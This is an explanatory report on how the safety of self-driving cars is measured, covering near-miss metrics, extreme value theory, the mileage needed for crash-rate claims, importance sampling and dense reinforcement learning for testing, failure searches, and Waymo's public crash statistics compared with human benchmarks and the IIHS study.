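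PET would add useful detail to the crosswalk tests in Tartu, where the policy usually passed behind a walking pedestrian, because it would distinguish a margin of two seconds from one of a tenth of a second. But PET doesn't account for speed, so a car 1.5 metres away moving at 2 metres per second also has a PET of 0.75 seconds. PET can also fail to identify an emergency stop, because if the car brakes hard, stops just short of the pedestrian and waits, the PET may be several seconds. The TTC just before the car braked would show the danger.

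Neither measure has an agreed threshold for a near miss. *AgentDrive* (2026) calls a TTC below 0.5 seconds unsafe and one below 1 second a near miss, while other studies use limits from 1.25 to 4 seconds. *Evaluation of Roadside LiDAR-Based and Vision-Based Multi-Model All-Traffic Trajectory Data* notes that researchers combine several measures and set their own thresholds. A near-miss rate, like a collision rate, is therefore hard to interpret without its definition. Both measures also need a second road user, so they can't show how close a car came to leaving the road.

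### Following closely at the same speed

A driver who follows ten metres behind a van for 40 minutes at the same speed has no finite time to collision (TTC), however small the gap, because the speed difference v_F − v_L is zero.

Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, replaces the assumption of constant speed with a question: how close would the cars come if the leader braked now? The follower keeps its current acceleration during a reaction time and then brakes as well. If both cars start at speed v and brake equally hard, the smallest gap is

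g + v²/(2b) − [vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b)],

where g is the current gap, b the braking rate, t the reaction time and a the follower's acceleration. A negative result means a collision. The risk score is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest gap to the current one, limited to values between 0 and 1.

With Laughter's central settings, a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the driver behind the van would hit it about 2.2 seconds after it began to brake. Acceleration matters at larger gaps. The table shows two cars travelling at 30 metres per second, 40 metres apart:

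| Follower's acceleration | TTC | Smallest gap if the leader brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | infinite | 10 m |
| 1 m/s² | infinite | 4.4 m |
| 2 m/s² | infinite | collision |

Laughter applied the measure to 745,540 moments of car-following on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51% of them, the follower was no faster than the leader, so time-to-collision (TTC) was infinite. The measure gave a risk above zero in almost all of those moments, and predicted a collision in 7.6% of them if the leader braked.

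Those percentages depend strongly on the assumptions, and across 27 combinations of reaction time and braking rates, the share of apparently safe moments that would end in a collision ranged from 0.3% to 66.4%. The measure is therefore more useful for ranking situations than for estimating how dangerous they are. A simulation supports the ranking. With gaps of 12 to 20 metres and the same braking by the leader, the share of followers that hit the leader rose from 22% to 60% as their initial acceleration increased. But the followers were IDM cars, and the Nanjing recordings contain no crashes, so nobody has yet shown that the measure predicts real crashes.

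### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

*Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics for estimating the probability of events more extreme than any in the data. Engineers use it with records of smaller floods to estimate how high a flood might get. Road safety researchers treat a crash as the extreme case of a near miss, in which the time to collision (TTC) falls to zero.

There are two common approaches. One divides the observations into blocks, such as hours, and fits a distribution to the worst event in each. The other keeps every event beyond a threshold, which uses more of the data. Beyond a strict enough threshold, such events approximately follow a known family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution. If h is the threshold for TTC, the probability that an event beyond it is a crash is

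P = (1 + ξh/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ and the shape ξ come from the data. Together they describe how quickly events become rarer as the TTC shrinks.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) fitted this curve to simulated traffic at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds. At one of them, h was 0.8 seconds, σ was 0.21 and ξ was −0.15. With these values, the formula gives a crash probability of 0.35%, or about one crash in 280 such near misses.

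The estimate is very sensitive to the shape. With the same h and σ, a shape of −0.20 gives one crash in 1,300 near misses, and a shape of −0.25 gives one in about 190,000. When Liu and colleagues fitted the curve separately to five repeats of the simulation at that junction, the shape ranged from −0.26 to −0.14. The scale and threshold also changed, which can offset some of the effect, but the extrapolation is clearly fragile.

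A negative shape parameter also limits how extreme an event can be. At another junction, the fitted curve had a minimum TTC of about 0.23 seconds, so it predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two there in three years.

The method needs several assumptions:

- Crashes must come about in the same way as near misses, only more severely. If a camera fails to detect a certain kind of trailer, the car may hit the first one it meets without ever having had a near miss with one.
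- The events must be independent and follow the same distribution. A queue of cars that all brake for the same pedestrian breaks the first condition, and rain after a dry morning breaks the second.
- The threshold must be strict enough for the curve to apply, yet loose enough to leave sufficient data.
- The observed hours must represent the period of the prediction.

The last of these is doubtful in the Leeds study, because the simulated traffic matched a weekday morning rush hour but the formula scales it up to every hour of the year, including nights. As printed, the formula also leaves out the number of near misses, so a junction with ten an hour would get the same prediction as one with a thousand if their curves had the same shape.

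### Near misses and recorded crashes

The Leeds study is still valuable because it checks its predictions against police records from 2021 to 2023. It compares simulated cars that follow fixed rules like those of IDM with cars driven by a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic from 19 countries. Predictions based on near misses among the rule-based cars were either zero or statistically invalid at all five junctions. IDM cars did no better, though neither model had been adjusted to the junctions except for the amount of traffic.

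Near misses in the learned traffic predicted crashes much better. When Liu and colleagues averaged the predictions from the five repeats, the results for all five junctions fell within the 95% intervals around the recorded crash rates. When they pooled the data first, the results for three junctions did. Both methods also predicted the most crashes for the junction that had the most.

This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the records contain only one to eight crashes per junction and the intervals are therefore wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year at every junction would also fall within all five intervals. A guess of one a year would have an average error of 0.53, slightly less than the 0.56 of the best predictions, although making that guess requires a rough idea of the crash rate beforehand, which the simulation did not need. Five junctions are enough to show that the learned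 traffic is more useful than uncalibrated rules, but not that near misses predict crashes accurately.

Simulated crashes were a far worse guide to real crash rates than simulated near misses were. In five simulated hours, three of the junctions had no crashes and a fourth had one, which scales up to 1,752 a year. At the fifth, the simulation implied 47,304 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 in the police records. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the network had plenty of near misses to learn from but hardly any crashes. This is a reason for caution about simulated collision rates in general, since traffic can look human and have realistic near misses while its crash rate is wrong by a factor of thousands.

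Earlier results are also mixed. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes a first attempt using extreme value theory as promising, and a later one on lane changes as having a relatively high error when compared with recorded crashes.

The largest comparison, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), matched hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with about 1.7 million police-reported crashes on some 165,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Segments with more hard braking per mile had more crashes, even after the analysis accounted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The link was statistically significant in both states.

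The link between hard braking and crashes is much weaker in California than in Virginia. The model relates the crash rate to the logarithm of the braking rate, with a coefficient of 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If these are natural logarithms, a road segment with twice as much hard braking has 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. With so many segments, even a very weak link can be statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the difference between the states. The braking records are also recent, while the crash records go back ten years.

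Hard braking is evidence about which roads are dangerous, but a conversion from braking to crashes that works in one state could fail badly in another. Using hard braking to judge drivers requires a further inference. A policy may brake hard because it follows too closely or because it reacts well when another driver cuts in, and one that never brakes hard may be careful or may fail to notice what is in front of it. To tell these apart, researchers would have to compare near misses with real crashes across many driving policies, but most of the policies discussed here have never driven a real car.

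## How much driving a claimed rate requires

Researchers count near misses largely because counting crashes takes so much driving. A short calculation shows that a car would need to drive about 60,000 hours without a crash to demonstrate that it crashes no more often than a human driver. The 10,000 scenes in which Cornelisse and colleagues tested their self-play agents last 25 hours in total.

### The rule of three

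Suppose a driver has a collision in a fraction p of scenes, and the outcome of one scene has no bearing on the next. The probability of n scenes without a collision is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is so large that this probability is below 5%, a clean record is good evidence against it. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. By this *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n after n independent units with no events. The units can be scenes, hours or kilometres, and the rule also applies to off-road events.

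Driving 10,000 scenes without a collision rules out collision rates above 0.03% per scene. The bound is 3/25 collisions per hour, or one every 8.3 hours. At an average speed of 40 km/h, that is one every 330 km.

Cornelisse and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 800,000 km for human drivers in the United States. Other researchers have used similar figures. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 847,000 km, and the Gigaflow researchers used one per 829,000 km. Driving 800,000 km at 40 km/h takes 20,000 hours, and showing that a driver matches the human rate takes three times as long, or 60,000 hours, without a crash.

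| Test without a collision | Driving time | Rates it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 nine-second scenes | 25 hours | more than one per 8 hours (330 km) |
| 44,097 eight-second Waymax scenes | 98 hours | more than one per 33 hours (1,300 km) |
| All 160,147 scenes in GPUDrive | 400 hours | more than one per 133 hours (5,300 km) |
| 24 million nine-second scenes | 60,000 hours | more than one per 20,000 hours (800,000 km) |

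The hours required depend heavily on the human crash rate used as the benchmark. Kalra and Paddock also give an estimate that includes unreported crashes, which doubles the human rate and so halves the hours. For San Francisco, Cornelisse and colleagues cite a rate as high as one crash per 24,800 km. A car could show that it matches this rate by driving 1,860 hours without a crash. Police-reported crash rates also leave out the light contact that a simulator counts as a collision.

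Collisions during the test raise the bound to 4.7/n for one collision, 6.3/n for two and 10.5/n for five. The Gigaflow researchers blamed their policy for five collisions in 98 hours of Waymax driving, or one every 20 hours, but that result is also compatible with a true rate of one every 9 hours.

### When the bound holds

The rule assumes that the scenes are independent. GPUDrive has only 160,147 recordings, so 24 million runs would use each one about 150 times, and a policy that gets through a scene once will probably get through it again. If 10,000 scenes came in groups of ten near-duplicates, they would be worth about 1,000 independent scenes, and the bound would rise from 0.03% to 0.3%. Counting every agent in a scene separately has the same problem, because the agents share a road and respond to each other. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022)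 calculates how much confidence test results justify when they may be correlated. Failures in a row call for more additional testing than the same number spread out.

If the scenes are a random sample of real driving, the bound applies to the average rate even when the rate varies with conditions, as it does for a driver that crashes only in the rain. For the bound to keep applying, the mix of conditions has to stay the same. A policy that fails only at roundabouts will have ten times the collision rate in a city with ten times as many roundabouts.

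The policy must also stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, so strictly speaking each round of training resets the count to zero. Choosing the version with the best record can also mislead, because if a team tests 20 versions whose true rates are all at the bound, it can expect one of them to have a clean record by luck.

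Finally, the traffic must be representative, and more simulation of the same traffic doesn't make it so. Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents applies only to traffic made up of cautious copies of the driver. In BehaviorBench, the self-play driver's at-fault rate was eight times as high among IDM cars as among copies. PufferDrive could simulate 60,000 hours, or 2.16 billion steps at ten steps a second, in under two hours on a consumer graphics card, but more runs among copies wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about the rate among IDM cars.

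### Kalra and Paddock's mileage argument

*Driving to Safety* is the usual source for the claim that nobody can prove a self-driving car safe by test-driving it. Kalra and Paddock, at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles a developer would need for three different goals:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
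| Show that the rate is no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance in the second row is much larger because measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The distance in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For a car only 5% safer than human drivers, that distance grows to 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving for the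 same fleet.

These are best cases because they assume the human rate is known exactly. That rate changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), and many crashes and injuries go unreported. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot show before cars go on sale that they are safe in terms of deaths and injuries. They recommend combining it with other methods, including simulation, and adapting regulation as evidence comes in.

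One reply is to count crashes instead of deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) argued that seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in most crashes when cars drive themselves. Bishop estimated that the test would require about a million miles, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Kalra and Paddock put the figure at 1.6 million miles and agree that this is feasible. But this works only if the car's crashes are about as severe as human drivers' crashes. Severity varied widely between the self-play drivers trained with and without human data, so two drivers with equal crash rates could kill very different numbers of people.

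The blog Driverless Future objects that the report divides deaths by miles driven, although a single driving error can kill several people. Using fatal crashes instead, with the blog's counts, lowers the human rate by 8% and so raises the required mileage by about 9%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the models from RAND and two companies use a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That inaccuracy doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact formula, and it has little effect on the larger figures, which assume dozens of deaths.

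A much safer car needs far fewer miles than the figure in the third row. A car ten times as safe as human drivers would have a 74% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The billions of miles are needed to tell apart two drivers who are nearly equally safe.

### Starting from prior evidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out anything known about the car before it goes on the road. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. The calculation then starts from a *prior*, which gives a probability for each possible crash rate, and updates it as results arrive. But when there are few or no crashes, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people could justify a complete one.

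In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied it to the RAND example, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to software updates and new cities.

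In their main example, the developer aims for a death rate ε, 100 times lower than the human rate p, and has confidence θ before road testing that the car meets this goal. The least favourable prior puts the rest of the probability just above p, because a car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets its goal are approximately

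θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε) × n).

Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and have to roughly double, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. If θ is 10%, they start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

The reduction in required driving is therefore justified only if the 90% figure is well supported. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this support could come from a simple safety system, separate from the learned driver, that stops the car and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A neural network trained by self-play does not by itself provide such support. Low collision and off-road rates in simulation could contribute to the prior, but someone would first have to show how simulated rates relate to real ones.

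With strong prior beliefs, the conservative method also requires a lot of driving once people die. Suppose 43 deaths occur and the developer wants to show that the rate is at least 20% below the human one. The RAND approach requires 5 billion miles, and the conservative method requires 79 billion. The conservative method requires more because the deaths are hard to reconcile with the goal of a car 100 times safer than a human, and the stated beliefs specify no probability for rates between that goal and the claimed rate.

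Even a small doubt about an update can also add millions of miles of testing. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the developer is certain that the new one is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the developer is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if only 80% sure, about 170 million. Developers who retrain a policy every month could not drive each version that far without a very large fleet.

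### Importance sampling

Another way to reduce the driving required is *importance sampling*, which makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects the estimated crash rate for the change. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one of every 10,000 drives, and the policy crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 drives, so 10,000 ordinary drives would probably contain no crash.

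Now let the dangerous cut-in happen in half of the runs. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test:

| | Share of real drives | Share of test runs | Weight | Crashes in 10,000 test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous cut-in | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 | 500 |
| No dangerous cut-in | 99.99% | 50% | 2 | 0 |

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the crashed runs' weights divided by the number of runs, which is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000. This matches the true rate, and the typical error of such an estimate is about 4%. Ordinary testing would need 50 million runs to observe 500 crashes, about 5,000 times as many.

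The method's estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, only if every situation that can lead to a crash in real traffic has some chance of appearing in the test. If the designers never include a mattress on the road, the estimate omits crashes with mattresses. Dangers that the designers judged unimportant can also change the estimate greatly. For example, a single crash in a run without a cut-in would have a weight of 2 and make the estimated rate 21 times as high.

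### Dense reinforcement learning

In real traffic, many vehicles make many decisions, and the weight of a run is the product of a ratio for each decision. If the test alters hundreds of decisions, the weights vary so much that a few runs determine the result. In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by altering very few decisions (*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, *Nature*). At dangerous moments, their program selects the vehicle that poses the greatest threat to the tested car, and a neural network sets the probability that that vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. All other vehicles behave naturally.

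Here reinforcement learning trains the traffic, not the tested driver. The network is rewarded for reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate, so it learns to make the test precise rather than as dangerous as possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because most of the data contains almost nothing dangerous. The *dense* version removes the harmless moments and trains on the rest. In one experiment it discarded 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

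On a simulated 400-metre drive along a two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 0.32% of the altered runs, compared with one in 6.3 million runs in natural traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the mix of crash types, the impact speeds and the near misses. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 altered runs instead of 190 million natural ones. This is strong evidence that the method works, because Feng and colleagues ran 234 million natural tests for comparison. But those tests included only about 37 crashes, too few to detect an error much smaller than 30%.

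An accelerated test can produce many crashes and still make a car look safer than it is. This happened with an earlier design, in which the network collected its training data with the same behaviour it was learning. Crashes became more and more frequent during training, but the finished test underestimated the true crash rate.

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving program, on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. "Unbiased" here means that the result matches the one from simulated natural traffic. Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed to measure rare events, but every error in the traffic model carries over to the result. This model covered moving vehicles and road layouts but not, for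 example, bad weather.

### Calibration to real crashes

Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to show whether a traffic model simulates them accurately. Part I of the Michigan assessment of Autoware (2026), by a group that includes Feng, addresses this by giving each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The program adjusts the probabilities of such errors until the simulated crashes have about the same mix of types as real ones.

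*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* reports 2.93 crashes per million miles for the simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The agreement is encouraging, but it is partly a result of the group tuning the errors to crash data. A harder test would be to predict crash rates in a city whose records were not used in the tuning.

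In this traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, or 1,000 times as often as a human driver. The tests also uncovered roundabouts where it stopped unexpectedly, a fault that its developers then fixed. But a crash rate this high is easy to measure without importance sampling, since 100,000 miles of ordinary simulation would contain about 300 crashes. The result shows that Autoware was far from ready, but it doesn't show that the method can distinguish a driver slightly better than a human from one slightly worse.

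### Searches for failures

Many test programs search for crashes without estimating how often they occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls this kind of search *falsification* and distinguishes it from estimating the probability of failure. Falsification looks for individual failures and usually covers a limited part of the possible ones. It can show that a failure exists, but it gives no rate unless someone works out how likely the conditions it found are in real traffic.

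Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for failures in a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. One method, *adaptive stress testing*, uses reinforcement learning to choose errors that lead to a collision, favoring likely ones. Another, *diffusion-based failure sampling*, repeatedly retrains a model that generates errors, using the errors that brought the vehicles closest together.

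| How the errors were chosen | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,000 | 0% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |

By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs put the collision rate in this scenario below 0.15%. The 94.6% and 3.1% figures measure how well the searches work, not how often the truck crashes. A true collision rate of 3.1% would have produced about 62 collisions in the random runs.

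The searches are useful for finding what to repair. Of the nine collisions from diffusion-based sampling, Warner and colleagues classed four as physically unavoidable and five as failures of the planner. But they based the size of the random errors on the largest error a sensor is allowed, not on measurements of a real sensor. So even with correct weights, the result would be a crash rate for a sensor that only just meets its specification.

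Sets of crash scenarios are similarly limited because they don't show how many kilometres of ordinary driving lie between crashes. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, tested Baidu's Apollo driving system on situations from Chinese crash records. The search found 84% of the safety-critical situations, a figure that measures how thorough the search was. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, found that earlier generators produce drivers who barely brake before impact and too many crashes of certain types. Their own set of over 4,000 crashes and near-crashes is closer to the real mix, which makes it fairer for comparing planners.

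In the Michigan assessment, Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of 33 test cases with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. This percentage cannot be converted into crashes per mile because the designers deliberately included more of the riskier cases. The assessment's rate of one crash every 330 miles comes from a separate test in simulated traffic, where every run had a weight.

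## Crash records from public roads

Calculating a crash rate on public roads doesn't require a model of traffic, but it does require records of both crashes and miles driven. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Most of what is known about driverless crash rates in the United States is therefore about Waymo.

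### Waymo's record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, the company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places. It counts every crash of a given severity, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
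|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% | −92% to −98% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

Waymo plots its own intervals as error bars. The intervals in the table are rougher, because they are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (about 3, 13, 80 and 183, from top to bottom) and treat the human rates as exact. Even at the least favorable end of its interval, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about a fifth of the human rate. The top row is based on about three crashes, so it is less certain than it looks. That count could still rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report saying so.

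An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, used the same methods on 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports. The current figures are 95% and 93%, so the reductions have persisted as the mileage has almost quintupled.

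The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. The table shows the main types among crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 |
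| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal crash reports to show that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle.

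If that ratio applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car in about 78 of them. Human drivers would have been hit about 85 times over the same distance, half of 169. So nearly all of the improvement seems to come from Waymo's cars running into others less often, while other drivers hit them about as often as they hit anyone else. A benchmark that counts only at-fault collisions would leave out most of these crashes, although people were hurt in all of them.

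### Building a human benchmark

Human crash rates differ greatly from place to place. Waymo reports 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparison with the national average could therefore make the same car look safe in one city and unsafe in the other.

Waymo builds its human benchmark from state records of crashes and mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its own cars have driven too little for a comparison. It then weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there, to account for the parts of each city its cars use most. If 80% of Waymo's miles were in a district with a human rate of 6 and 20% in one with a rate of 2, the benchmark would be 5.2. Waymo can't adjust for some other factors, such as time of day. Crash rates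 are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are yearly averages.

People also fail to report many crashes to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for this by dividing the recorded rate by 0.68, the estimated share of injury crashes that are reported. This correction is a national estimate and may be wrong for a particular city, but without it Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

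The other rows of the first table have no such correction, which if anything favours the human drivers. Airbag deployment is a useful threshold because it doesn't depend on what anyone later decides to report. Lower thresholds are much harder to match. In 41% of the crashes Waymo reported to the regulator, excluding those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A human driver might not check for damage after such a crash, let alone report it.

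Finally, the human and fleet rates must count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. Nationally, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A fleet's rate is per vehicle, so it should be compared with the second figure. Several simulation studies cite a human rate of about one reported crash per 800,000 km, which appears to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. The national rate per vehicle is one crash per 490,000 km, an easier standard to meet than the one those studies use.

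### Objections to the company's studies

The most obvious objection is that Waymo is assessing its own safety. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the company's figures but quotes a supporter who concedes that they would be more credible if they came from someone else. The supporter replied that the data are public and nobody else had done the work.

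In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger compared driverless cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. According to their IIHS summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they removed duplicates from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, then discarded incidents that happened off public roads, involved no real crash or occurred with the automation switched off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but not a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene.

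By this standard, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an uncertainty interval of roughly 60% to 76% based on the 64 crashes.

The overall result supports Waymo's claim, but the cities don't line up:

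| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |

The Austin sample was small. For San Francisco, Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker result may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as police-reportable. If a city's police record few minor crashes, human drivers will seem to have few, and a fleet that reports every crash will look worse by comparison. The two columns also cover different periods and different outcomes, so they don't contradict each other.

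The result also depends on the institute's judgement of what a person would report. Jang had a language model apply a written version of a similar rule to the same kind of reports, and it classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 22%. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its advantage would shrink to about 61%. The institute's study also isn't fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions. Jang found that such descriptions can omit police involvement. In 46% of the crashes where the federal form names a police agency, the model classed the crash as not reportable and the company's narrative didn't mention the police.

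A second objection is that many driverless cars are empty, so there are fewer people on board to injure. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Excluding empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so they explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that its airbags deploy with or without a passenger. The reduction in airbag deployments is as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats can't explain most of the result.

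The human benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a careful driver in a new car would be. Waymo says it wants to measure the effect on existing traffic, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which followed earlier work led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, found 92% fewer injury claims against Waymo than against the general population of drivers, and 90% fewer than against drivers of recent models. Newer cars therefore account for little of the difference, but these figures don't show how Waymo compares with sober drivers.

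The group Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, calls this wrong. Impact NYC's claim is hard to reconcile with Waymo's own count, which works out to one such crash per 90 million miles, compared with an average of one per 5 million for human drivers in Waymo's cities. New York's for-hire drivers would have to be almost twenty times as safe as that average to match Waymo, unless Impact NYC counted serious crashes differently. Waymo says that no public data allow a proper comparison with taxis.

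The objections about coverage are stronger. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo also gives no separate rate for fatal crashes, because its cars have driven too few miles to detect a difference. The figures are therefore good evidence about injuries on city streets in mild weather, but very little evidence about other conditions or outcomes.

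### Other operators and the federal reporting rules

The same federal reports cover Waymo's competitors but don't include mileage, so we can't calculate crash rates from them. The IIHS study found 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, compared with 89 for Waymo including supervised driving. Cruise's record would be worse than that of human drivers if its 50 crashes happened over 10 million miles, but much better if they happened over 50 million. We can't calculate a rate for Tesla's robotaxis without mileage either. Robotaxis in Chinese cities don't appear in the reports because the rules apply only to crashes on American roads.

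Because mileage data is missing, Jang compares the kinds of crashes each group has rather than how many. This allows every operator to be included, but Waymo still dominates the data. Operators also record driverless driving differently, so the most natural way to select driverless crashes from the files yields 455 from Waymo and one from another operator. When Jang leaves out the largest operator, the remaining driverless cars still seem to rear-end others much less often than they are rear-ended, but the ratio could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45.

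NHTSA's reporting rules come from a Standing General Order that it issued in 2021 and loosened in 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current version. A company must report a crash on a public road if its automated system was engaged within the 30 seconds before it. The report is due within five days if:

- someone dies or goes to hospital,
- an airbag deploys,
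- the car hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or
- a vehicle has to be towed.

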